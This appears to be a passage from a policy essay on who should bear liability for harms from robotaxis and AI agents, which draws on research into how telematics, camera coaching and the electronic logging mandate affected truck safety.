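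The same reasoning applies to a family's own car. If it ran the same software as the robotaxi, it would have the same driver, and it would be odd for the developer's responsibility to end with the sale. Walker Smith and Wansley do not make this argument. Their article covers pollution, congestion, privacy and fares, and it leaves compensation for crashes to other legal scholars, such as Mark Geistfeld, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin. But they warn that burdens on robotaxis alone would push people towards private automated cars. They would prefer one rule for all kinds of travel, with special rules for fleets as a fallback.

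They also offer some support for the operator-first view. Fleet owners can follow complicated rules more easily than private owners, and regulators meet less resistance from a few companies than from tens of millions of drivers. They add that this advantage may not last, because private automated cars will be harder to regulate once many people own them.

Regulators cannot simply wait for crash statistics. The United States has about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo, the country's largest robotaxi company, had driven only about 200 million miles by February 2026. At the national rate, that distance would involve fewer than three fatal crashes, too few for a useful comparison. Walker Smith and Wansley therefore treat the trustworthiness of the company as the best available proxy for the safety of its cars.

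### Liability as a test of trustworthiness

*Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes that states find out which companies deserve trust by granting permits only to those that accept full liability for whatever happens while their systems are driving. An injured person would then have one defendant, and the company could recover money from its suppliers later.

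The idea works because a company knows more about its own software than a regulator does. Suppose the average crash costs $100,000. A company whose cars crash once in a million miles would pay 10 cents a mile for its crashes, and a company whose cars crash ten times as often would pay $1. If the fare leaves 50 cents a mile to cover crashes, only the safer company can afford to accept liability, so the regulator can tell the two apart without inspecting any code.

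Changing Lanes reports that Waymo accepts liability for its driving system, even in cities where Uber looks after the cars. Tesla, by contrast, states in its manual that owners of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system are responsible for the car at all times. The Mercedes-Benz case shows why a regulator should read the contract. In 2022 the trade press reported that Mercedes would take legal responsibility for crashes under its DRIVE PILOT system, and Changing Lanes believed it. The following year the safety expert Phil Koopman pointed out that the company had accepted only liability for defective products, which the law imposes anyway. Mercedes's subscription terms send claims to the customer's insurance first and bar the customer from joining a class action.

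The test has weaknesses. A company with too little money to pay a judgment loses little by accepting unlimited liability, so a state must also require insurance or capital. California, for example, requires companies that test or deploy automated vehicles to show that they could pay a $5 million judgment. A company can also be confident and wrong. And liability did little to discipline Cruise, which accepted fault for its San Francisco crash. Changing Lanes calls Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian, of between $8 million and $12 million, trivial beside the more than $10 billion that General Motors had already lost on the business. It argues that Cruise's lack of candour with the California regulator, which suspended its permit, did far more damage. This suggests that the power to suspend a large company's operations may be more useful than the power to make it pay damages.

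When it made the proposal in 2026, Changing Lanes knew of no jurisdiction that had formally adopted it, although Britain's self-driving entities come close.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

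In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.5 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber has asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to fit features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, another business-friendly group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury itself mainly blamed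 the driver.

That last point is fair. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so McGee was supposed to be watching the road, and a case about driverless operation would be easier to bring against a developer. But Tesla also influenced how McGee used the system. Electrek stresses that the jury saw internal Tesla evidence and considered how the company had marketed Autopilot. The victims had also never agreed to Tesla's terms, so no wording in an owner's manual could have settled their claims.

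The verdict shows that selling to consumers does not by itself protect a developer from liability. As a way of making cars safer, it was slow, since the jury ruled in 2025 on a 2019 crash. It was also unpredictable, because more than four-fifths of the award was punitive damages, which the appeals court may reduce or cancel. A Florida bill that would have limited such awards died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

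In 2012, the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor feared that strict liability for manufacturers would make smaller companies uninsurable and leave the market to the big ones. Changing Lanes replies that insurers can price a liability that a company accepts in advance much more easily than unpredictable jury verdicts. It adds that experts in 1993 wrongly expected systems such as adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable without legal limits on claims. It admits that a $200 million punishment would probably destroy a small company under either arrangement. The objection is more serious for AI agents, because their insurers have hardly any past claims to learn from. Developer liability could therefore concentrate the market in much the same way as restricted access.

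### When the customer buys an agent

Waymo both develops its driving software and operates the cars, so anyone who sues it is suing the company that can change the software. But a bank that buys an agent cannot retrain the model, and it cannot inspect the model's internals if the model runs in the developer's data centre. The developer trained and tested the model, can observe failures across many customers, and can change the model for all of them at once.

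The EU's AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it, keep its logs, and assign people to oversee it. A diligent deployer might do all this, discover a fault in the model, and have no way to fix it.

Suppose a fault costs each of 1,000 buyers $5,000 a year, and the developer could remove it for $1 million. The repair is worthwhile because it would prevent $5 million in losses every year. But if the buyers bear their own losses, no single buyer would pay for the repair, and the developer's only reason to make it is the fear of losing customers. That fear may be weak if buyers cannot tell which developer's model is safer. Making the developer pay for the losses would put the cost on the company that can remove the fault.

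Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that this is incomplete. The developer knows the model best, including failures that its customers cannot see, but only the organisation using the agent knows whether a database is live or a test copy, what its contracts forbid, and who has to approve a payment. If the developer decided which actions the agent could take, it would have "authority without consequence", because the organisation would answer for the results. Wang therefore argues that developers should have strong powers over whether to release a dangerous model, and that the organisation should have the final say over each important action.

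Wang compares official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and finds more support for shared duties than for control by developers. The EU's guidance leans furthest towards developer control. The conclusion is convenient for Wang, who works for Ond Holdings and recommends an approval system from their own earlier paper, but the point about context is sound. That point concerns who should decide and leaves open who should pay. An organisation could choose its agent's permissions and still have a claim against the developer if the model exceeded them.

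The PocketOS case shows how hard it would be to divide the blame. The companies that made its model, built its agent and stored its data might each have prevented the loss, and so might PocketOS itself. To decide which of them should have acted, a court would need evidence from the companies it might blame.

Wang's reply is much weaker for consumers. The developer of a personal agent usually chooses its default permissions, and many users will presumably leave them alone, so one company controls both the model and most of what it may do. The company still doesn't know which photos a family treasures, but it can decide whether a deletion is reversible. The case for developer liability therefore depends partly on who the customer is. It is strongest where no operator exists, because the developer controls more of the risk, and weaker where a skilled operator sets the permissions.

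### Evidence that would favour each view

- Operators first: lower failure rates among supervised users than among private users of the same system, after allowing for selection effects, would support this view. It would count against it if the rates were similar, or if early operators' practices needed staff and money that later adopters lack.
- Wider release: this view gains support if ordinary users report kinds of failure that companies had missed, and developers fix them before many more people suffer. It loses support if most consumer failures go unreported, or if well-publicised ones keep happening.
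- Developer responsibility: the best evidence would be a fall in harm after a developer became liable, among fleets and private owners alike. Evidence that organisations using the same agent have very different failure rates would count against it, since the cause would then lie mostly in how they set it up.

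## Whether supervision with recorded data makes truck driving safer

The operator-first view assumes that an organisation with records and staff will use them to prevent harm. Truck carriers have had such records since the late 1980s, when they began putting computers in their cabs. Researchers have since compared how drivers behave when supervisors act on the data and when they don't.

### Why carriers bought onboard computers

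Carriers could choose between two kinds of device. A trip recorder logged when the engine was on, how fast the truck went and how hard it braked, and the carrier read the data after the driver returned to base. A more advanced system also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher, who assigned trucks and drivers to loads, and let the dispatcher send messages to the driver. In 1992 a trip recorder cost about $500, and the hardware for the advanced system cost $3,000 to $4,000.

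A trip recorder helps a carrier check its drivers and diagnose engine faults. The advanced system also helps the carrier coordinate its trucks. Long-distance drivers used to stop every three or four hours to telephone the dispatcher, who otherwise had little idea where a truck was or when it would be free for another load.

*Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (Hubbard, 2003) used US Census Bureau data on individual trucks to estimate the value of each use of onboard computers. In 1997, trucks with the advanced system covered 13 per cent more loaded miles in each period of use than trucks with no onboard computer. The gain had been smaller in 1992, perhaps because carriers needed time to learn the system. About three-quarters of the benefit came from long hauls in ordinary trailers, where a dispatcher who knows a truck's position can often find it a return load. Hubbard found little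 evidence that closer checks on drivers had raised utilisation.

These gains were commercial. Hubbard estimated them at about $16 billion a year across the industry, enough to explain why carriers bought the equipment long before the federal government required electronic logs. They bought it largely to run fuller trucks, but it also let them supervise drivers.

The computers also changed who owned the trucks. Some drivers are contractors who own their trucks, while others are employees who drive the carrier's. Owners have good reason to drive gently because they pay for the wear, but a carrier can't order them to accept a return load and has to bargain over it. A carrier can assign the load to an employee, but before onboard computers it could not tell how the employee had driven.

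A recorder largely solves the second problem, which makes employee drivers more attractive to carriers. Baker and Hubbard (2004) tested this in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, using truck surveys from 1987 and 1992. They found that driver ownership of trucks fell as carriers adopted onboard computers, most of all on long hauls. Trucks with computers also used less fuel per mile, and the difference was greater for employees than for owners, which is consistent with employees driving more gently once the carrier could check. Carriers also subcontracted less and grew larger.

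So monitoring helped create the large, supervised fleets that are now examples of accountable operators. It also makes simple comparisons misleading, because trucks with computers differ from trucks without them in who owns them and where they go, and either could affect the number of crashes.

### From a hard brake to a conversation

Modern systems add video. *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains* (Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical one, with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. The system monitors the truck whenever the engine is on but saves a clip only when a measurement crosses a threshold. For example, if a driver brakes at more than 0.3 g (losing about 6.6 miles an hour every second), the system might save the 30 seconds before and the 60 seconds after.

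*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) examines a system in which the vendor's staff checked each video clip for about 60 kinds of behaviour, from texting to rolling through a stop sign, and scored its severity from 0 to 4. A supervisor at the carrier selected the clips that scored 3 or 4 and watched them in private with the driver, in the same week if possible. They discussed what had gone wrong and what the company expected, and the supervisor logged the session. Later clips could show whether the driver had changed. Promptness seems to matter, since a Virginia Tech study found that coaching worked better within a week of the event, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022).

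Coaching drivers doesn't take a company much time, though a driver who works alone has nobody to do it. One vendor told Camden and colleagues that a session takes about ten minutes, that about a quarter of drivers need one in the first two months, and that only 1 per cent do after that. A typical manager coaches 75 drivers, so seeing a quarter of them once would take about three hours. The vendor had an interest in making coaching sound easy, but even several times as much work would be feasible for a company with a safety department.

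### Two carriers, before and after

Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski, of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, ran one of the first independent studies of video coaching. They followed drivers at two carriers for 17 weeks of ordinary deliveries. For the first four weeks, the cameras recorded, but the warning light in the cab was off and managers could not see the clips. For the next 13 weeks, the light was on and managers coached drivers. Recorded safety events per 10,000 miles fell by 38.1 per cent at one carrier and 52.2 per cent at the other.

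These are large falls, but the study had no control group, as Bell and colleagues point out. The weather, the traffic or the carriers' routes may have changed between the two periods. Drivers may also have learned what sets off the camera. A driver who brakes more softly will produce fewer clips, even if they still text at the wheel. The study also cannot separate the effects of the light and the coaching, because they began together.

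In a more recent British study, *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026), 30 drivers received personalised reports on their driving for five weeks. During that time, their rate of unsafe events was 47 per cent lower than in the previous four weeks. After the reports stopped, it fell by another third. The study had no control group, so it is impossible to tell whether the drivers had formed good habits that went on improving or the rate had been falling all along for some other reason.

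Safety events also differ from crashes. A hard brake, for example, can be the right response to another driver's mistake. Researchers count safety events because crashes are too rare for a small study. If trucks crashed once per million miles, a fleet of 20 trucks that each covered 70,000 miles a year would have one or two crashes annually, and a drop from two to one would not show that driving had become safer.

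Camden, Hickman, Hanowski and colleagues estimated the value of fitting video systems to every large truck in the United States. With equipment at an average price, the benefits were about 1.7 times the costs on the more cautious assumption that the systems prevented 20 per cent of the relevant crashes, and 4.5 times if they prevented 52.2 per cent. The 52.2 per cent figure is the fall in recorded events at one carrier. The analysis assumes that crashes across the country would fall by the same proportion, but they may not. The team found only two empirical studies of crash reduction, along with eight case studies on vendors' websites that put the share of preventable crashes at 61 to 80 per cent.

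### Lights, coaching and a control group

Bell and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ran a much better trial. They tested whether a warning light was enough or whether a supervisor had to talk to the driver. They used 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to two companies. One delivered goods to convenience stores in refrigerated trucks, and the other sent technicians to oil and gas sites in pickups.

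The trial ran from April 2012 to July 2014 and had four periods. In the first, no driver received individual feedback. In the second, one group of sites had only a light that flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre, and another had the light and weekly coaching. The two groups swapped in the third period, and in the fourth all individual feedback stopped. A control group had cameras throughout but no lights or coaching. The researchers assigned the oil and gas company's sites to groups at random, but not the delivery company's.

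The vendor normally adjusted its cameras' thresholds as drivers learned to drive more softly and set off fewer recordings. The researchers kept the thresholds constant to avoid bias from those adjustments and to match earlier studies. They analysed one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day, nearly 60,000 clips in total. Their main measure was the share of clips that scored 3 or 4 for severity.

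| Period | Seriously risky driving, feedback sites | Seriously risky driving, control sites | No seat belt, feedback sites | No seat belt, control sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10.5% | 12.6% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Lights only (sites not yet coached) | 7.5% | 9.8% | 19.4% | 40.1% |
| Lights and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% | 14.2% | 40.1% |
| After feedback stopped | 4.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 25.3% |

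(The control figures for the two feedback periods are the same because the researchers combined them.)

Risky driving fell at the control sites too, so a before-and-after study without controls can overstate the effect of supervision. The fall was significantly larger than at the control sites with lights and coaching together, but not with lights alone. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of seriously risky driving with both fell 48 per cent further than at the control sites and 39 per cent further than with lights alone. The pooled counts imply a smaller advantage of about 28 per cent over the control sites, presumably because the model weights the groups differently. Coaching probably helped, but the size of its effect is less clear.

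The comparison puts the lights at a slight disadvantage, because they respond only to harsh manoeuvres and cannot detect a phone or an unfastened belt. If the lights halved the number of hard brakes but drivers were on the phone just as often during the remaining ones, the share of risky clips would not change. Bell and colleagues accept that lights might do better on a measure limited to manoeuvres.

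Both companies already required seat belts and banned hand-held phones. Yet before the feedback began, more than a fifth of clips at the feedback sites, and almost a third at the control sites, showed somebody without a belt. Coaching lowered that share at the feedback sites, but after it stopped, their improvement in belt use was no longer significantly greater than the control sites'. The feedback sites' reduction in risky driving lasted at least until the trial ended.

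Supervisors did not coach everyone they should have. Of the drivers with a serious clip during the coaching period, 88 per cent had at least one session, but at one site only 52 per cent did. The trial also did not measure whether coaching reduced crashes. The vendor, worried about liability, gave collisions no severity score, so the researchers left them out. Concern about liability therefore kept the most important events out of a safety study, which is a problem for the view that liability makes companies learn from accidents.

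### When managers stop coaching

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety in the United States, sponsored a test of a device without video. The device compared the truck's speed with the local limit, checked whether the driver had fastened the seat belt, and gave spoken warnings such as "check your speed". If the driver did not respond soon, it recorded a violation. The carrier's managers received a weekly report and were supposed to coach the driver. The Virginia Tech institute fitted the device to 20 trucks, which covered about 1.45 million miles in 11 months.

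FMCSA's *Safety Technology Evaluation Project #2* (2016) found no significant fall in the rate of safety-critical events, such as crashes, near-crashes and drifting out of a lane. But two-thirds of drivers had fewer events that were their own fault, so a larger study might have found a modest benefit. The fall in violations was much clearer. In the first two weeks of feedback, the rate of speeding was 37 per cent lower than before, and the rate of seat belt violations was 56 per cent lower.

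The improvement in belt use lasted, but speeding returned almost to its original level by the end of the study, even though the device was still in the trucks. The managers had made little use of the weekly reports or the website, and their coaching had dropped off by then. Speeding may have needed a manager's attention, unlike belt use, because slowing down delays a driver and fastening a belt to silence a warning does not.

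The fall in seat-belt violations was also less valuable than it sounds, because 85 per cent of the violations in the sample the researchers checked happened in parking lots and 93 per cent happened at under 15 miles an hour. A carrier could report a large improvement on this measure while hardly changing the risk of death.

Together, the two trials suggest that the device reveals bad driving and that most of the lasting improvement comes from how the organisation responds. This only partly supports the operator-first view. It favours organisations that assign somebody to act on the data, but a company can buy the equipment and neglect the coaching, as this carrier did. A bank would be in the same position if it logged everything its AI agents did but nobody read the logs. To correct an agent, the bank would have to change the agent's permissions or instructions, whereas a carrier can talk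 to the driver.

The person who acts on the data can also be a parent rather than an employer. *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* describes a randomised trial of drivers aged 16 and 17 who had committed traffic violations. Feedback from a device reduced the miles they drove while speeding but not their rate of risky driving events. Both fell when the researchers also taught parents how to discuss the data without judging. The families didn't need a safety department, but they needed training and a parent willing to have the conversation. An adult who uses a personal AI agent usually has nobody to review the data with them in this way.

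### What drivers object to

In *Data Driven*, Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, takes the drivers' side. Levy asked long-distance truckers what had attracted them to the job, and they consistently answered that they didn't want anyone looking over their shoulder. Monitoring takes away much of that independence. According to Levinson (2023) in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, the book describes how a distant dispatcher, with the truck's data on one screen and the Weather Channel on another, may overrule a driver who thinks the weather is too dangerous. In that case, monitoring gives the decision to the person who knows less about the road.

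The more fundamental objection is that monitoring tries to correct drivers' behavior without changing the pay system that encourages it. Carriers usually pay long-distance drivers by the mile and often pay nothing for the hours they spend waiting to load or unload, which gives drivers a financial reason to drive too fast and for too long. Levy would change how carriers pay drivers and give drivers the overtime protection that most American workers have, and describes technology that covers up such problems as "digital duct tape". Levy also argues that surveillance pushes experienced truckers, who are the safest, to quit and leaves the roads to beginners who mind it less.

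Levy's evidence on safety mostly concerns electronic logs of working hours, so it does not refute the trials of coaching. But speeding returned in the federal study, as one would expect if drivers still gained by hurrying. The trials also can't resolve the point about experienced drivers, because Bell and colleagues followed vehicles, and a new employee could take over a truck when its driver left. A site's record might improve because its drivers became more careful or because some of them resigned.

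Carriers reply that cameras protect drivers from false accusations. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* describes a survey of legal and insurance experts by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the research arm of the industry's main trade association. The experts estimated that when footage from driver-facing cameras was available, it cleared the driver in 52 per cent of insurance claims and 49 per cent of lawsuits.

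Protecting drivers in court is a weaker reason to film the driver than to film the road, however. The legal experts also estimated that driver-facing footage proved the driver negligent in 39 per cent of cases, and that road-facing footage cleared the driver in 63 per cent, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Most of these experts defend carriers or work for them, and their estimates came from experience. A carrier that mainly wants to protect its drivers in court could point the camera at the road. The better reason for a driver-facing camera is that it shows phone use, fatigue and unfastened seat belts.

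Drivers seem unpersuaded by driver-facing cameras, which they rated 2.24 out of 10 on average, according to ATRI (2023). Bulk Transporter's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval* reported that women rated the protection of their privacy 34 per cent lower than men did, and that several complained of voyeurism or sexual harassment by the employees who reviewed their footage. An organisation that supervises people with recorded data therefore also has to supervise whoever watches the recordings. Approval was 87 per cent higher where carriers used the footage for specific preventive safety work, but even 87 per cent above the average would be only about 4 out of 10.

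Some drivers don't mind monitoring, possibly depending on its purpose. *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* reports interviews about fatigue in which 33 participants described how electronic monitors and diaries might help drivers rest and obey the rules. None of them raised privacy when discussing the devices, which included eye trackers. They liked the automatic break reminders and reduced paperwork, both of which help the driver directly.

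### Cameras with AI

The newest cameras use AI to recognise what a driver is doing as it happens. Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching* describes a system in which a voice in the cab tells a driver who looks down at a phone to put it away. A hard brake is no longer needed to trigger the system, and the driver hears about the mistake within moments rather than days. A spoken warning about a phone could well work better than the flashing light in the trial by Bell and colleagues, which could not detect phones.

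Samsara, which sells such cameras, reports that fleets using its cameras, alerts and coaching together cut their crash rate by 73 per cent over 30 months. The report draws on data from more than 2,600 fleets, according to FreightWaves' *AI safety solutions see 73% reduction in crash rates, Samsara report*, and unlike most of the earlier research, it counts crashes. But 73 per cent is too high an estimate of what the full system adds. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports that among fleets with at least 175 vehicles, those with the full system achieved the 73 per cent reduction, while the figure for fleets of that size overall was 37 per cent. The difference is large, but Samsara did not assign the full system at random. A carrier that pays for it and keeps up the coaching for 30 months probably cares more about safety than one that doesn't,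 and may also have been replacing old trucks or dismissing reckless drivers.

Independent researchers have mostly studied other questions. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025), from Virginia Tech, compared cameras made by Motive, Samsara and Lytx. The researchers staged unsafe behaviour on a test track, recorded whether and how quickly each system raised an alert, and surveyed 188 truck drivers about the systems' quality. The results can help a carrier choose between cameras, but they don't show whether the cameras prevent crashes, because a driver can ignore even an accurate alert.

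Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 managers and followed up with drivers for *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, the best recent independent work on what happens inside carriers. They concluded that results depend less on the technology than on how a company builds it into training and its relations with drivers. Video helped when a supervisor used it to work out what had happened, because neither side had to argue from memory. Drivers became numb to constant alerts, and those who relied on automation for too long could lose vigilance and judgement. Interviews can't show how often any of this happens, and managers may overrate their own part in it. Still, the conclusion agrees with the two trials, which used older equipment and measured behaviour directly.

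None of these independent studies measured whether AI cameras reduce crashes. ATRI was still looking for carriers for a study of how driver-facing cameras affect safety, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams*. The most useful volunteer would be a carrier with thousands of trucks and many depots. It could switch on the alerts at some randomly chosen depots, add coaching at others, leave the rest unchanged, and count the crashes and the drivers who quit at each depot.

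## Whether large carriers' results carried over to small ones

The carriers in the coaching trials all had managers who could act on what the devices recorded. Most American trucking companies are too small to employ such a manager, but in December 2017 the federal government required most of them to install electronic logging devices, which many large carriers had installed voluntarily years earlier. The mandate therefore shows what happened when late adopters had to copy one part of the early adopters' practice.

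### What the early adopters' records showed

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour working period and must then take 10 hours off. They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. FMCSA issued a rule on electronic recorders in 2010, but a federal appeals court struck it down the next year, mainly because the agency had not addressed the risk that carriers would use the devices to harass drivers. The judges also noted that the agency had no estimate of how much safer the existing recorders made trucks.

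Hickman, Camden and colleagues made such an estimate for FMCSA in *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014). They collected five years of records from 11 carriers, covering 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes. Their model multiplied each truck's mileage by factors for its carrier, the year, its type of route and its other safety equipment. The last factor, R, was the ratio of the crash rate for trucks with a recorder to the rate for trucks without one. The best estimate of R was 0.883, or 11.7 per cent fewer crashes per mile for trucks with recorders. These trucks also broke the driving-hours limits 53 per cent less often.

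The rate of crashes that the carriers judged preventable was only 5.1 per cent lower for trucks with recorders, so the difference must have been larger for crashes that were not the truck driver's fault. The recorders are very unlikely to have caused that larger difference, because they are meant to stop tired people from driving and ought to have most effect on crashes that are the driver's fault. Perhaps the trucks with recorders used safer roads or travelled at quieter times, in ways that the model did not account for.

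The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, objected to the sample. The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSA's Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) reports that nine of the 11 carriers had more than 1,000 trucks and the other two had over 100, while 97 per cent of American fleets have 20 or fewer. This criticism is right, and Hickman and colleagues had already conceded that their data leaned towards large for-hire carriers. They added that too few small carriers used recorders for anyone to assess the costs and benefits for them.

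Some of the foundation's other objections are weaker. It found 83,000 crashes alarming for so few companies, but some of the carriers counted scrapes in parking lots. It also complained that the researchers had dropped a twelfth carrier, which had systematically fitted recorders to new drivers' trucks. If new drivers crash more often, including that carrier would have made the recorders look less effective than they were.

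The OOIDA Foundation also concluded that recorders do not reduce fatigue, because the study found no significant difference in fatigue-related crashes. The counts it reproduces work out at 5.4 such crashes per 100 million miles with a recorder and 6.9 without, or about a fifth fewer with one. But the study included only 987 fatigue-related crashes, and after adjustment the researchers could not rule out chance. The study therefore leaves it uncertain whether recorders reduce fatigue, and does not show that they have no effect.

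### The forecast

FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) required most drivers who had to keep daily logs to use an ELD from 18 December 2017. Carriers with older recorders could keep them for two more years, and trucks built before model year 2000 were exempt. The agency forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

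FMCSA valued the avoided crashes at $572 million a year, less than the rule's costs of about $1.8 billion. The rule passed its cost-benefit test only because the agency expected it to save $2.4 billion in paperwork. The costs included $790 million a year for complying with the hours rules. The agency therefore knew that compliance would be expensive for the industry, but how drivers tried to make up for the lost time also turned out to matter.

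### What happened at small carriers

Supply chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller examined the mandate using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. (A crash is recordable if it kills someone, causes an injury that needs prompt treatment away from the scene, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow.) They compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices long before. The mandate changed little for the large carriers, and they faced the same weather, traffic and police as the small ones. If only the small carriers changed, the mandate is the most likely reason.

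*Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) is a working paper released a year after the mandate began. The peer-reviewed version, *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), put more emphasis on how drivers had reacted.

According to the University of Arkansas's summary of the published version, carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Small carriers' crashes did not fall, and may have risen.

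The working paper's figures come from FreightWaves' *Recent study finds ELD mandate had no significant impact on crash rates*. They separate the months of light enforcement (December 2017 to March 2018) from the strict enforcement that followed.

| Working paper, 2019 | Before the mandate | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections with hours violations, owner-operators | 10.7% | 8% | 6% |
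| Inspections with hours violations, large carriers | 0.85% | 0.89% | 0.75% |
| Change in unsafe-driving violations, owner-operators | – | +22.7% | +35.3% |
| Change in unsafe-driving violations, large carriers | – | −1.8% | +5.5% |
| Average weekly crashes, all carriers | 1,717 | 1,912 | 1,703 |

The weekly crash totals are weak evidence of the mandate's effect. Light enforcement ran mostly through the winter, when roads are worse. FMCSA had forecast about 35 fewer crashes a week, or 2 per cent of the usual number, but the weekly average moved by around 200 between periods, so an improvement of the forecast size could easily have gone unnoticed.

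The comparison between small and large carriers is more informative. Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, reports that crashes rose by 11.6 per cent among owner-operators and by 9 per cent among carriers with two to 20 trucks. By Lockridge's account, the control group included seven large carriers. These are changes in the number of crashes, so part of the rise may have come from small carriers driving more miles. There is good evidence that the promised improvement did not arrive quickly. The evidence that the mandate made the roads more dangerous is weaker, although Balthrop thought it likely.

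Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the one on crashes. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic" fall in speeding violations across the industry, according to the trade magazine CCJ.

The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. Bryan's "before" period ran from August 2017 to March 2018, so it included more than three months when the mandate was already in force. If drivers began to speed when the devices arrived, those months would have raised the baseline and made the later fall look larger. Bryan also had no control group, and an industry total can fall while one-truck carriers get worse. But large carriers' unsafe-driving violations rose slightly in the working paper, so the differences in periods and groups may not fully explain the disagreement.

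Bryan's explanation for the fall is consistent with the coaching trials. Many carriers bought their logging device as part of a larger telematics system, which also showed the office how fast each truck was going. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes the mandate as the backbone for wider monitoring by companies. Someone in a carrier's office may see the speed data and call the driver, but an owner-operator with one truck has the same data and nobody to make that call.

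### Why drivers sped up

Criminologists call it offence displacement when, for example, police watch one street and burglars move to the next. Scott and colleagues applied the idea to monitoring at work. An electronic logging device (ELD) makes it harder to drive for too long, but the logging rule doesn't address speeding.

Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile and used to drive 720 miles in 12 hours, at 60 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours in the logbook. With an accurate electronic log, the driver has to stop after 11 hours and 660 miles, and loses $36. To earn as much as before, the driver must average about 65.5 miles an hour. At that speed, the truck has 19 per cent more kinetic energy in a crash.

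Scott gave much the same explanation in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, saying that the mandate had reduced productivity, so drivers had to work faster. Delays make this worse, because waiting for a warehouse to unload the truck uses up the 14-hour working period. Trading less fatigue for more unsafe driving may also be bad for safety, because earlier research, according to the University of Arkansas, linked fatal truck crashes only loosely to fatigue and much more closely to unsafe driving.

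This was foreseeable. More than three years before the mandate took effect, Hickman and colleagues cited an industry report in which drivers worried that electronic logs would give them a reason to speed.

The comparison can't show whether large carriers are immune to displacement, because the eight in the control group had installed their devices years before the data began. Some of their drivers may also have sped up in the first few months, until managers noticed or dispatchers began to assign loads that fitted the legal hours. One-truck carriers may eventually adapt as well, but the data ended less than nine months after the mandate began.

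Speed limiters on trucks would prevent this particular response. The OOIDA Foundation, which opposed the logging mandate, worried that safety campaigners would use the findings to demand them, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*. Balthrop was wary of limiters too, since car drivers stuck behind two slow trucks may take risks. Federal regulators have since withdrawn a proposal to require limiters because, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it is dangerous to force trucks to travel more slowly than the traffic around them.

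### Selection effects and missing managers

Careful companies probably did buy the devices first and would have had fewer crashes anyway, but this selection effect can't fully explain the disappointing result. Hickman and colleagues adjusted for the carrier, so their estimate depends on comparisons between trucks in the same company. A carrier's general attitude to safety affects all its trucks, so it can't account for the 11.7 per cent.

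Selection could still occur within a company. A manager might assign recorders to the best drivers or the easiest routes, and the researchers had no data on the drivers' characteristics. They identified the carrier that gave its recorders to new drivers, but they could have missed a less obvious pattern.

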